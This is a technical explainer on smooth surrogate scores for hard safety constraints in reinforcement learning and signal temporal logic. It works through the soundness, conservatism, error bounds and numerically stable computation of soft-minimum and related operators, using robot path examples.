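# Smooth surrogates for hard safety constraints in policy optimisation, and the guarantees they keep

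## What is a hard safety constraint, and why can gradient methods not use it directly?

A hard safety constraint is a requirement that a system must meet in every case the requirement covers. For example, a delivery robot must never drive into a pedestrian, and a grid controller must never cause a blackout. Most machine learning methods measure how a score changes when the system changes slightly, then adjust the system to improve the score. A hard constraint is either met or broken, and a slight change to the system rarely switches it from one to the other, so the constraint usually gives training no direction for improvement. Researchers therefore train on a smooth stand-in for the constraint, called a surrogate. Surrogates are used in control theory, reinforcement learning, neural-network verification and language-model training, and they differ considerably in how much they guarantee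 about the original constraint.

### Policies and how training changes them

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters and written θ. Training adjusts θ to increase the expected total reward.

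When the possible actions form a short list, the network computes one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a robot approaches a pillar and can steer left, steer right or go straight on, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are then about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A stochastic policy draws its action at random with these probabilities. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest logit, which here is left.

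The gradient of a score lists its rate of change with respect to each parameter. Often the reward can't be differentiated because it comes from a physical machine or a simulator. Policy-gradient methods instead run the stochastic policy for a batch of episodes, record how well each one went, and shift the parameters so that actions from the better episodes become more probable. If g is any score of a whole trajectory, the gradient of its expected value is the expected value of g · Σ ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. This formula requires differentiating only the policy's probabilities, not g.

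### The forms a constraint takes

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. Four forms are enough here.

| Form | Requirement | The robot and the pillar | Hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action in every state | the chosen action lies in the safe set for that state | never steers at the pillar, wherever it stands | yes |
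| Safe trajectory | every state from start to finish lies in the safe set | never touches the pillar during a run | yes |
| Limit on failure probability | P(any unsafe state in the episode) ≤ δ | touches it in at most one run in a thousand | no |
| Limit on average cost | E[total cost of the episode] ≤ d | averages at most 0.1 contacts per run | no |

An action can satisfy a safety constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a robot driving fast towards a wall may not have hit anything yet but already be unable to brake in time. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, treat this as the central difficulty of constraints that must hold at each step of each episode. Their algorithm works out the safe states backwards from the end of the episode, so that it only picks actions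 whose possible next states are also safe. A constraint on single actions therefore protects a whole trajectory only if the definition of a safe action excludes any that could lead to a state with no safe way to continue.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank constraints by strength. Hard constraints are the strongest and hold at all times. Probabilistic constraints hold with a given probability, and soft constraints, the weakest, only encourage safety. They class limits on expected total cost as soft. If each crash has a cost of 1, a robot can keep crashing in one of every ten runs and still meet a limit of 0.1. The exception is a limit of exactly zero, which, if costs cannot be negative, means that costly runs have probability zero. Some probability limits apply to each step and others to the whole episode. A policy that is safe with probability 99.9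 per cent at each of 1,000 steps, independently, completes only about 37 per cent of its episodes without a failure.

Papers in this literature use the word "hard" inconsistently. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) applies it to a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction as the table above. There, a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per trajectory, while a hard one requires that a mobile robot never crash into a pedestrian. The following sections use "hard" in this strict sense.

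Only some applications need constraints that are hard in the strict sense. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in power systems, and they require accurate models and some tolerance of over-caution. Soft constraints suit exploration in simulation, or small overshoots from which the system can recover. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under the stricter formulations usually earn less reward.

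### Why the exact rule gives no useful gradient

In this example, the robot passes the pillar along a path with four waypoints. The margin at each waypoint is the gap between the robot and the pillar in metres, counted as negative if they overlap. A positive margin means the requirement is met, a negative one means it is broken, and the size shows by how much. The margins are 0.9, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, so the robot hits the pillar at the third waypoint.

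The hard constraint can be written as an indicator that equals 1 if all four margins are positive and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0, and it stays 0 if the third waypoint moves outward by a centimetre, so the gradient is zero and training has no direction to follow. At ten centimetres the indicator jumps to 1 and has no derivative. Beyond that point the gradient is zero again, whether the robot clears the pillar by a centimetre or by a metre. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, works through this case for the step function and calls the derivatives "uninformative" because they are zero almost everywhere.

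The argmax, the operation that picks the highest logit, has the same defect. If the logit for "straight on" rises from 0 to 0.5, the greedy robot still steers left. Its choice changes abruptly, and only where the highest logits tie. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), a method for retraining a policy without losing its safety, starts from an indicator of whether the argmax is among the safe actions, which combines both problems. This indicator captures safety exactly, but gradient descent cannot use it because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

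The minimum is a milder obstacle. All four margins are positive exactly when the smallest one is, and the smallest margin, −0.1, does respond to small changes. But its gradient depends only on the third waypoint. The same network steers the robot at every waypoint, so a step that pushes the third one out by 20 centimetres might pull the second one in by 35. The second margin is then −0.05, the gradient depends only on that waypoint, and training can go back and forth between the two. Where two margins tie for smallest, the derivative does not exist. These problems get worse with longer requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time such as "avoid the pillar until you reach the door", because their scores nest minima and maxima. According to *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), many of the gradients can then be zero, and the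 rest can be concentrated at a single point of the trajectory.

One way to handle the indicator without smoothing the rule is to use the probability of failure. Each episode either fails or does not, but under a stochastic policy this probability varies smoothly with θ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to extend the policy gradient to any bounded score of a whole trajectory, including indicators. The method can then enforce only a limit on the probability of failure, which is weaker than the hard rule. The signal is also sparse when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes will contain no failure about nine times in ten, and so no information about what to avoid.

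Mestres and colleagues found that the raw indicator tended to stall learning in practice. For their humanoid robot and drone, they switched to a cost summed over the steps of the episode. This cost also varies among safe states, falling as the state gets further from the edge of the safe set. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the average cost within its limit also enforces the probability limit, apart from a small error that comes from giving later steps less weight. However, the cost limit can rule out a policy that the probability limit would allow. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for fifty steps in one run out of a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01 but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run.

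Another option is to leave the constraint out of the gradient and enforce it when the agent acts. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes outside mechanisms such as safety filters as a common way to impose constraints at every step. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, build the restriction into the policy by removing unsafe actions from its distribution, rescaling the remaining probabilities and sampling from the result. This keeps the constraint hard during training and deployment, provided the set of safe actions in each state is known. Anisimov and colleagues object to runtime filters because the certification covers the filtered system and not the policy itself, and because a filter may hide that the policy has lost safe behaviour it had learned. Anyone who wants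 the parameters themselves to be safe still needs a surrogate.

### Sound and complete surrogates

A surrogate comes with a threshold, the value it must reach to prove that the hard constraint holds. The average margin is a simple first candidate because it is smooth and every waypoint contributes to its gradient. For the path above, the average margin is 0.425, well above zero, even though the robot hits the pillar.

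A surrogate is sound if reaching its threshold implies that the hard constraint holds. The average margin with a threshold of zero is therefore not sound. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) give the same definition for temporal-logic scores in *SparseMax-∂STL* and explain why soundness matters in optimisation. The solver works only with the surrogate, so it accepts any trajectory that reaches the surrogate's threshold. If some of these trajectories violate the hard constraint, a solver that minimises effort may well return one of them, since violating the constraint often takes less effort.

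A higher threshold can repair the average. Suppose the corridor is so narrow that no margin can exceed 1 metre. If one of the four margins is zero or negative, the other three add up to at most 3, so the average is at most 0.75. An average above 0.75 therefore proves that all four margins are positive. The repaired surrogate is sound, but it rejects many safe paths. A path that clears the pillar by half a metre at every waypoint scores 0.5 and fails. With 100 waypoints the threshold rises to 0.99, and almost no path passes.

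A surrogate is complete if it accepts every case in which the hard constraint holds. The indicator is sound and complete but provides no useful gradient. The repaired average is sound but far from complete, and its rejection of safe paths is known as conservatism. Much of the work on surrogates is an attempt to reduce conservatism without losing soundness. The soft minimum, −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k hᵢ) for margins hᵢ, is much less conservative than the average because it is always slightly below the true minimum and so needs a threshold of only zero. With k = 10, it gives the half-metre path a score of 0.36 and accepts it. It still rejects some safe paths. For example, a path with margins of 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6 scores −0.02, although the robot misses the pillar by 5 centimetres. Larger values of k bring the soft minimum closer to the true minimum, and in the limit the surrogate accepts every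 path whose margins are all positive, a property called asymptotic completeness.

### Three questions to put to a guarantee

Proofs that a policy is "safe" can differ from paper to paper in what the guarantee covers, when it holds and which policy it applies to.

A guarantee may cover a state, a trajectory or an average over many trajectories, and it often covers less than it appears to. Four positive margins prove that the robot is clear of the pillar at four waypoints, but not along the path between them, where it could still cut the corner. Damera and colleagues state the same limit for their own theorems, which hold only at the sampled moments. The guarantee in *SAFEADAPT* covers every state in which at least one action is unsafe, but it depends on a finite list of those states and applies only to the task for which someone has labelled the unsafe actions.

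When a safety guarantee takes effect matters most if training takes place on real hardware. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim for safety only after training has converged from those that also aim for it during training. Limits on cumulative cost are usually paired with the first aim, and constraints at each step with the second. Safety from the first episode needs prior knowledge. Shi and colleagues assume a known safe way of acting to start from, because without one a learner cannot avoid unsafe states in its first episode. Mestres and colleagues prove an intermediate guarantee, that with high probability a policy that starts out safe stays within a bounded distance of its limit at every update. The guaranteed probability falls as the updates add up, and their robot experiments did not meet all the conditions of the theorem.

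The policy in the theorem may also not be the one that acts. The greedy robot with logits 2, 1 and 0 steers left every time. If the same network samples its actions, the robot drives at the pillar 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that it does so at least once in ten such encounters is about 61 per cent. Suttle and colleagues prove safety for the policy that samples. Anisimov and colleagues guarantee safety at every update, but only for the greedy version of the policy. They explicitly exclude random sampling, although the standard algorithm they use for retraining collects its data that way.

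## How does a soft minimum work, and how far is it from the true minimum?

For n margins h₁, …, hₙ and a sharpness k above zero, the soft minimum is

s = −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k hᵢ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Small and negative margins dominate the sum. At k = 10, a margin of −0.1 adds about 2.7 to it, and a margin of 0.6 adds about 0.0025. The logarithm and the division by −k then bring the result back to the units of the margins, such as metres.

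### The bounds and their proof

Let m be the smallest margin. Its term exp(−km) is the largest of n positive terms, so the sum is at least exp(−km) and at most n · exp(−km). Taking logarithms and dividing by −k, which reverses the inequalities, gives

m − (log n)/k ≤ s ≤ m.

The right-hand inequality makes the soft minimum sound, because if s is positive, then m is positive, and so is every other margin. The left-hand inequality limits how conservative the soft minimum is, because it means the soft minimum accepts every path whose smallest margin exceeds (log n)/k. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, prove the same bounds and note that the error is largest when all the margins are equal.

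Pulling exp(−km) out of the sum gives the exact gap:

m − s = (1/k) log(1 + Σ exp(−k(hᵢ − m))),

where the sum now runs over the other n − 1 margins. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this expression to show that the gap is never zero when there are two or more margins. It is small if one margin lies far below the rest, and it grows with every margin that comes close to the smallest.

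For a path with margins of 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and k = 10, the four exponentials are 0.0067, 0.0498, 0.0003 and 0.0498. They add up to 0.1066, so s is about 0.22. The true minimum is 0.3, so the gap is about 0.08, below the general bound of 0.14. Most of the gap comes from the tie, since two equal smallest margins alone give a gap of (log 2)/10, or about 0.07.

On longer paths, the soft minimum can fall much further below the true minimum. With a hundred waypoints, each with a margin of 0.1, the soft minimum at k = 10 is 0.1 − (log 100)/10, or about −0.36. The path is safe, but it fails the surrogate constraint until k exceeds (log 100)/0.1, which is about 46. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of waypoints, so 10,000 waypoints with the same margin would need a k of about 92.

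The gap is smaller for a path that comes close to an obstacle only once. If one waypoint has a margin of 0.1 and the other 99 have margins of 0.6, the gap at k = 10 is only 0.05. The soft minimum is then about 0.05, which is still positive, so the path is accepted. The soft minimum is conservative mainly for paths that stay close to an obstacle for a long stretch, as when a robot follows a wall.

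This conflicts with fine sampling. Adding waypoints helps catch collisions between them, but doubling their number along the wall lowers the score by (log 2)/k, or 0.07 at k = 10, even though the robot's path is the same. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) uses a soft minimum over all the waypoints of a generated robot path, and its main guarantees hold only at the waypoints. The method can tolerate the gap between the soft and true minimum because the soft minimum only has to move the path in a safer direction before a second stage repairs any remaining violations.

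### The gradient

Differentiating s with respect to one margin gives

wᵢ = exp(−k hᵢ) / Σ exp(−k hⱼ).

These weights are positive and sum to one, and the worst margin gets the largest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the policy parameters θ is Σ wᵢ ∇hᵢ, a weighted average of the margins' own gradients. In the four-waypoint example, the two waypoints at 0.3 get 47 per cent each, the one at 0.5 gets 6 per cent and the one at 0.8 gets 0.3 per cent. (The gradient formula printed by Gilpin and colleagues lacks the minus signs in the exponents. Code copied from it would put most of the weight on the safest waypoint.)

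The weights are positive, so improving any margin raises the score. They also sum to one, so the score can't change by more than the largest change in any margin.

### Similar formulas that err the other way

Some functions similar to the soft minimum overestimate the true minimum. One is the exponentially weighted average Σ wᵢhᵢ, with the weights above. It is never below the minimum, because an average of the margins can't be lower than the smallest of them. *STLCG++* (2025), a method for computing temporal-logic scores, lists this average alongside log-sum-exp as a typical smoothing and says only that soundness may matter, depending on the application.

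The other variant divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call this form mellowmax. It approximates the minimum when its sharpness is negative. Dividing by n adds exactly (log n)/k to the soft minimum, so the result lies between m and m + (log n)/k.

Suppose a robot passes a pillar with margins of 0.3, 0.3, −0.02 and 0.3 metres, so it overlaps the pillar by two centimetres. At k = 10, the three formulas give the following values.

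| Formula | Value (true minimum −0.02) | Used as a minimum | Used as a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −0.032 | never too high, sound | never too low, not sound |
| Log-sum-exp with the sum divided by n | 0.107 | never too low, not sound | never too high, sound |
| Exponentially weighted average | 0.015 | never too low, not sound | never too high, sound |

The last two are positive although the robot hits the pillar. The last two columns assume a threshold of zero. If the threshold is raised to (log n)/k, a value above it guarantees that the true minimum is positive for both formulas. For the divided form, raising the threshold is equivalent to using the soft minimum with a threshold of zero. For the weighted average, the guarantee follows from an identity that Wei, Li and Zhang (2026) use in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety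 Corridors*. In its version for the minimum, the soft minimum equals the weighted average minus E/k, where E = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ is the entropy of the weights. Entropy ranges from zero, when one margin has all the weight, to log n, when all the weights are equal, so a weighted average above (log n)/k implies a positive soft minimum. With the raised threshold, the weighted average rejects every path that the soft minimum rejects, and some others.

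The weighted average also has a worse gradient. Its derivative with respect to hᵢ is wᵢ(1 − k(hᵢ − A)), where A is the average. This is negative for any margin more than 1/k above A, so in the example, moving the robot further from the pillar at one of the three safe waypoints lowers the score. The sizes of the four derivatives add up to 1.4, so the formula can magnify changes in the margins. Asadi and Littman found the same property when they used the weighted average to estimate the value of actions, and in a problem with only two states, the estimates never settled.

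An overestimate of the minimum can still be useful for finding failures. If it is negative, the true minimum is negative too, so the path breaks the constraint. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, call this property reverse soundness and consider it more important than soundness when searching for violations.

### The maximum

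A maximum expresses a requirement that at least one of several conditions holds, such as reaching one of four charging points. The soft maximum is (1/k) log Σ exp(k hᵢ). By the same proof with the signs reversed, it lies between the true maximum M and M + (log n)/k. Its gradient weights are exp(k hᵢ)/Σ exp(k hⱼ), which are largest for the best margin. Unlike the soft minimum, the soft maximum errs in the unsafe direction, because it can be positive when every condition fails. If the robot misses all four charging points by five centimetres, each margin is −0.05, but the soft maximum at k = 10 is about 0.09.

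Subtracting (log n)/k from the log-sum-exp maximum makes it sound, because the result can't exceed the largest margin. Replacing it with the weighted average Σ hᵢ exp(k hᵢ)/Σ exp(k hⱼ) also works, for the same reason. Gilpin and colleagues pair this average with the log-sum-exp minimum, so neither operator overestimates. When a requirement nests minima and maxima, one operator that overestimates can invalidate the guarantee for the whole requirement.

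For the maximum, the weighted average is the less conservative correction because, as Wei and colleagues show, it amounts to subtracting E/k instead of the worst case (log n)/k. They describe the free space ahead of a robot as a union of overlapping regions, each with its own margin function. Deep inside one region, that region's margin dominates, so the entropy E is close to zero and the weighted average subtracts little. Subtracting (log n)/k shrinks the usable space by the same amount everywhere, which can close off a narrow passage.

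### Choosing the sharpness

The value of k is meaningful only relative to the scale of the margins. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every margin by 100, so k must be 100 times smaller to give the same result. Margins in different units need a common scale before they can be combined. For a robot arm working beside a person, Damera and colleagues divide each distance or speed margin by its own limit.

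A larger k narrows the gap but makes the gradient switch more abruptly between nearly tied margins. In the earlier example, where training on the true minimum could alternate between two waypoints, the first step left the second waypoint with a margin of −0.05 and the third with 0.1. At k = 10, the soft minimum gives the second waypoint 82 per cent of the weight and the third 18 per cent, so the next update still depends partly on the third. At k = 100, the third gets almost no weight, and training can alternate between the two again.

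The soft minimum's gradient is a weighted average of the margins' own gradients, so it can't be larger than the largest of them at any k. It does change faster as k grows. If no margin moves by more than δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most kδ. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, therefore aren't quite right to describe the trade-off as one between conservatism and the size of the gradient, or to say that the gradient can become large where margins tie.

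Other formulas can improve on this trade-off only slightly if their weights change no faster. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) prove this for the maximum in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*. At k = 1, log-sum-exp overshoots the maximum by up to log n. Any other convex function that never falls below the maximum, and whose gradient changes no faster, must overshoot somewhere by at least about 0.81 log n when n is large. Reversing the signs gives the same result for lower bounds on the minimum, so another formula under these conditions could reduce the soft minimum's largest error by at most about a fifth.

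The result depends on measuring a change in the margins by its largest entry. Samakhoana and Grimmer point out that if changes are measured by Euclidean length instead, the error need not grow with n. The sparsemax minimum of Damera and colleagues has this property. It chooses non-negative weights pᵢ that sum to one and minimise Σ pᵢhᵢ + (γ/2) Σ pᵢ², then subtracts γ/2 from the minimised value. The score lies between the true minimum and γ/2 below it, for any number of margins. At γ = 0.2, the Euclidean limit on how fast its gradient can change is the same as for the soft minimum at k = 10. The path with a hundred waypoints then scores 0.001 and narrowly passes, whereas the soft minimum gave it −0.36.

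Sparsemax also keeps the gradient on the violation when a path is long. The soft minimum gives every waypoint some weight, so many harmless waypoints can outweigh a few bad ones. If v waypoints share the worst margin and N others lie a distance d above it, the bad ones get v/(v + N exp(−kd)) of the total weight. In the robot-arm simulation, the arm enters the person's zone for 18 or 19 samples and then waits just outside. When Damera and colleagues lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds while holding the worst-case error fixed, the share of the weight on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a sound log-sum-exp score but stayed at 1 with sparsemax. In 40-second tasks, a simple gradient-based solver typically needed 17 to 20 updates to reach a safe trajectory with log-sum-exp, and one or two with sparsemax.

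A large enough k would also restore the weight, but how large depends on the distance d, which is not known before the optimisation. One drawback of sparsemax is that it gives exactly zero weight to margins well above the smallest, so the solver has no advance information about a waypoint that is about to become critical. Sparsemax also understates the minimum by more than a log-sum-exp score with the same worst-case error does when only a few margins tie for smallest and the rest are far above. In 3 of the 32 sparsemax runs at 40 seconds, the solver never reached its own threshold.

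Some solvers can avoid the approximation. The smallest margin is at least zero exactly when every margin is at least zero, so Han and colleagues give the solver one constraint per margin. This is exact and needs no k, but the number of constraints grows with the length of the path. Rabiee and Hoagg chose a soft minimum partly to avoid that growth. When training requires a single score, k is still a compromise, and people often start with a small value and raise it during training.

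### Computing it safely

The formula can fail for ordinary margins if it is evaluated as written. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the exponents above which the exponential overflows: about 11 in 16-bit half precision, 89 in single precision and 710 in double. At k = 100, a robot that overlaps a pillar by 12 centimetres produces an exponent of 12, which exceeds the half-precision limit, so the score becomes minus infinity and the gradient is undefined. At the same k in single precision, if every margin is above about 1.04 metres, all the exponentials round to zero and the score becomes plus infinity.

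The standard remedy is to find the smallest margin m first and then compute s as m − (1/k) log(1 + Σ exp(−k(hᵢ − m))), which is the exact-gap formula rearranged. No exponent is then positive, so nothing overflows, and any term that rounds to zero is negligible. Blanchard and colleagues show that this version is about as accurate as the direct one. They recommend computing the logarithm with the library function log1p, which stays accurate when the sum is tiny.

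Implementation details can still undermine the guarantee. Programs that process several paths at once often pad the shorter ones with dummy values. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for evaluating temporal-logic scores in parallel, uses finite dummy values to keep the derivatives defined. According to its documentation, extreme margins or sharpness settings can invalidate the numerical guarantees. The proof that s never exceeds m also assumes exact arithmetic. A tiny positive score may be a rounding error, so the threshold in code should be slightly above zero.

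## When does a positive score prove that a whole temporal specification is met?

A soft minimum handles rules in which every margin must be positive. Many tasks also include events that only need to happen once, such as reaching a door, or that must happen in a certain order. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Each rule has a score, called its robustness, which is positive when a path satisfies the rule and negative when the path breaks it. Robustness is computed from nested minima and maxima, and smoothing them is safe only if the smoothed score can never exceed the true score.

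### The robustness score

An STL rule is built from elementary conditions, such as "the robot is clear of the pillar", each with its own margin. Larger rules combine smaller ones, and a rule's robustness is computed from the robustness of its parts.

| Rule | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A fails | robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two |
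| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always A | A holds at every time in a window | minimum over the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some time in a window | maximum over the window |
| A until B | B holds at some time in a window, and A holds up to that time | maximum, over possible times for B, of the smallest margin involved |

Suppose a robot must follow the rule "always avoid the pillar, and eventually reach the door". Its path has four waypoints, with pillar margins of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 metres. The door margins, which are positive inside the doorway, are −3.0, −1.8, −0.7 and 0.1. The "always" part scores 0.2, the "eventually" part scores 0.1, and the whole rule scores 0.1. The robot therefore satisfies the rule, and would still do so if every waypoint moved by less than 10 centimetres.

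For linear systems with linear conditions, mixed-integer programming can optimise the exact score, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. When Gilpin and colleagues optimised a smooth score instead, the time to converge grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### Why the direction of the error matters

*Smooth Operator* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) replaces every minimum and maximum with its log-sum-exp version, which overestimates maxima. If a robot has two chances to reach a charging point and stops 5 centimetres short both times, the smooth "eventually" at k = 10 scores −0.05 + (log 2)/10, or about +0.02 in metres, even though the robot never reaches the point.

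The soft minimum elsewhere in the rule does not reliably correct a falsely positive score. For example, the requirement to reach a charger may score 0.02 even though the robot never reached one. If the robot must also avoid a pillar, and that requirement scores 0.5, the soft minimum of the two scores is still about 0.02, so the whole rule gets a positive score although it was not met.

"Until" is especially prone to this error. Damera and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to be in a green disc at some point in a two-second window and stay out of a red disc until then. The window contained 21 time steps, and the robot could meet the requirement at any of them. On one test path, the robot cut 1.5 centimetres into the red disc before the window opened and was in the green disc throughout the window. The earlier violation counted against every step, so all 21 had the same score, −0.015.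 The soft minimum lowered these values by about 0.06, and the log-sum-exp maximum over 21 equal values added 0.1, giving a final score of +0.024.

This can lead an optimiser to return an unsafe path. Damera and colleagues used a gradient-based solver to find the path that needed the least effort while keeping each smooth score at or above zero. With plain log-sum-exp, the solver returned a path that met all the smooth constraints but cut 5.8 centimetres into the red disc. The path stayed 4.5 centimetres outside the disc with a version of log-sum-exp corrected to be sound, and 8.7 centimetres outside with the sparsemax score.

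### Negation reverses the error

The robustness of "not A" is the robustness of A with its sign reversed. If a smooth score is never above the robustness of A, its negative is never below the robustness of "not A". Negating a sound approximation of A therefore gives an unsound approximation of "not A".

For example, a rule forbids a robot from staying in a doorway for both steps of a two-step window. The robot is 5 centimetres inside the edge at both steps, so the robustness of "always in the doorway" is 0.05 and the rule scores −0.05. The soft minimum at k = 10 replaces 0.05 with 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02. Reversing the sign gives the rule a score of +0.02, even though the path breaks it.

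The solution is to rewrite the rule before smoothing it, so that negation applies only to elementary conditions. "Not always A" becomes "eventually not A", "not eventually A" becomes "always not A", and "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B". Negating "until" produces another operator, called "release". The margins of elementary conditions are exact, so reversing their signs introduces no error. The doorway rule becomes "eventually outside the doorway". Its margins are −0.05 and −0.05, so an approximation that never overestimates the maximum rejects the path. According to Gilpin and colleagues, any STL rule can be rewritten this way, and the length of the result is proportional to that of the original.

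A positive score proves only that the rule is met as written, and the position of a negation changes what the rule requires. Gilpin and colleagues print the obstacle rule in their test with several charging stations as "not always in an obstacle". A robot can satisfy that rule by being outside the obstacles at a single moment. They presumably meant "always not in an obstacle", which is how they write the rule in their other examples.

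### A score that never overestimates

Gilpin and colleagues, as noted earlier, pair the soft minimum with the exponentially weighted average for maxima, so neither operator overestimates. The proof of soundness starts with the elementary conditions, whose scores are exact, and works outwards. At each operator, suppose that the smooth scores of the parts are no higher than their true robustness. Then:

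1. The smooth operator, applied to the smooth scores, gives at most what the exact operator would give for the same smooth scores.
2. The exact minimum or maximum can't fall when its inputs rise, so replacing the smooth scores with the true ones gives a result at least as high.

The smooth score of the combined rule is therefore at most its robustness. Repeating the argument up to the whole rule shows that a positive smooth score implies positive robustness, at any sharpness. The order of the two steps matters because the weighted average can fall when one of its inputs rises, so the argument uses monotonicity only for the exact operators.

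Gilpin and colleagues also prove asymptotic completeness, which means that for any given path and rule, the smooth score comes as close as desired to the robustness once k is large enough. The soft minimum's error shrinks as k grows, by the bound given earlier. For the weighted average of m values, they bound the error by

(a₁ − aₘ) / (1 + exp(k(a₁ − a₂))/(m − 1)),

where a₁ is the largest value, a₂ the second largest and aₘ the smallest. This bound shrinks as k grows, unless the two largest values tie. In that case it stays the same at every k, so the printed proof has a gap. The theorem is still true, because the entropy identity given earlier limits the error to (log m)/k, with or without ties.

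Asymptotic completeness is a property of the score, not the search. A solver can still get stuck on a path that violates the specification when a satisfying path exists, because robustness usually has many local maxima.

### How errors add up through nesting

An exact minimum or maximum doesn't magnify errors in its inputs, so if no input is off by more than 0.1, neither is the result. A smooth operator also adds an error of its own. Welikala and colleagues, and Damera and colleagues, therefore bound the total error recursively. The bound at each operator is the most error the operator itself adds, plus the largest bound among its parts. The bound for the whole rule is the largest sum of these added errors along any route from the outermost operator to an elementary condition.

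For the rule about the pillar and the door, with 21 time steps and k = 10, the "and" has two inputs and contributes (log 2)/10, or 0.07. The "always" and the "eventually" each contribute (log 21)/10, or 0.30, but they are on different routes, so only one counts. The total is 0.37. Every path with robustness above 0.37 gets a positive score, and paths with less may not. Requiring the robot to stay at the door for four steps puts an "always" inside the "eventually", which adds (log 4)/10 and raises the total to 0.51.

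This total is known before any optimisation, so it can guide the choice of k. Welikala and colleagues note that k can differ between levels of the rule, which helps when the margins have different scales. Their calculation also covers measurement error. In their experiments, a possible error of 0.01 in each elementary margin added 0.01 to the bound for the whole rule.

The way a program groups its operations can also change the result of a smooth operator. *GradSTL* (2025), a method for training neural networks on STL rules, uses smooth minima and maxima that take two values at a time. Log-sum-exp gives the same result whether it is applied in pairs or to a long window all at once, because the nested logarithms and exponentials cancel. Many other smooth operators lack this property. Damera and colleagues point out that splitting a sparsemax operator into nested ones changes its value and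 adds to the error bound.

### Evidence from optimised paths

Gilpin and colleagues compared their score with plain log-sum-exp and with an earlier sound score, the arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019). A simulated robot with two driven wheels had to avoid an obstacle, visit an intermediate target and reach a goal within 11 time steps. The robot's starting position and direction and the solver's first guess were random. Each method ran 20 times or for 100 seconds, whichever gave more runs.

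| Score optimised | Mean true robustness | Standard deviation | Mean solving time | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum with weighted average, k = 1 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 11.9 s | Python |
| Log-sum-exp for both | −0.120 | 0.336 | 11.9 s | Python |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −5.467 | 1.240 | 0.5 s | MATLAB |

At these speeds, the two Python methods had 20 runs each and the MATLAB method had roughly 200. Comparing the two Python methods with each other is fairer than comparing either with the MATLAB method, although Gilpin and colleagues don't give the sharpness they used for plain log-sum-exp. The low result for the arithmetic-geometric mean may partly reflect the different solver. Gilpin and colleagues think the likely cause is this score's many local optima and lack of smoothness at some points. The score is sound, so the result also illustrates that a sound score can still be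 hard to optimise.

The table reports the true robustness of the paths, not the smooth scores. At k = 1, a single "always" over 11 steps can put the smooth score as much as log 11, or about 2.4, below the true robustness. A path could therefore satisfy the rule without having a positive smooth score.

Such a low k can make a plan less sensitive to disturbances. In another example with k = 2, the robot arrived early at its targets and stayed as long as possible, because the score rewarded every good time step and not only the best one. But a low k can also make the only available path score as a failure. Gilpin and colleagues tested a narrow tunnel between two obstacles that the robot had to pass through to reach the goal. With k = 10, the solver found a way through, apart from some clipping of the obstacles between time steps. They could not find a satisfying path with the arithmetic-geometric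 mean. They did not report a run in the tunnel at low k, so the example shows that k = 10 was sharp enough but not whether a lower k would also have worked. The general bound suggests that a small k would be a problem, because over 21 steps an "always" can lower the score by up to 0.30 at k = 10 but by up to 1.5 at k = 2.

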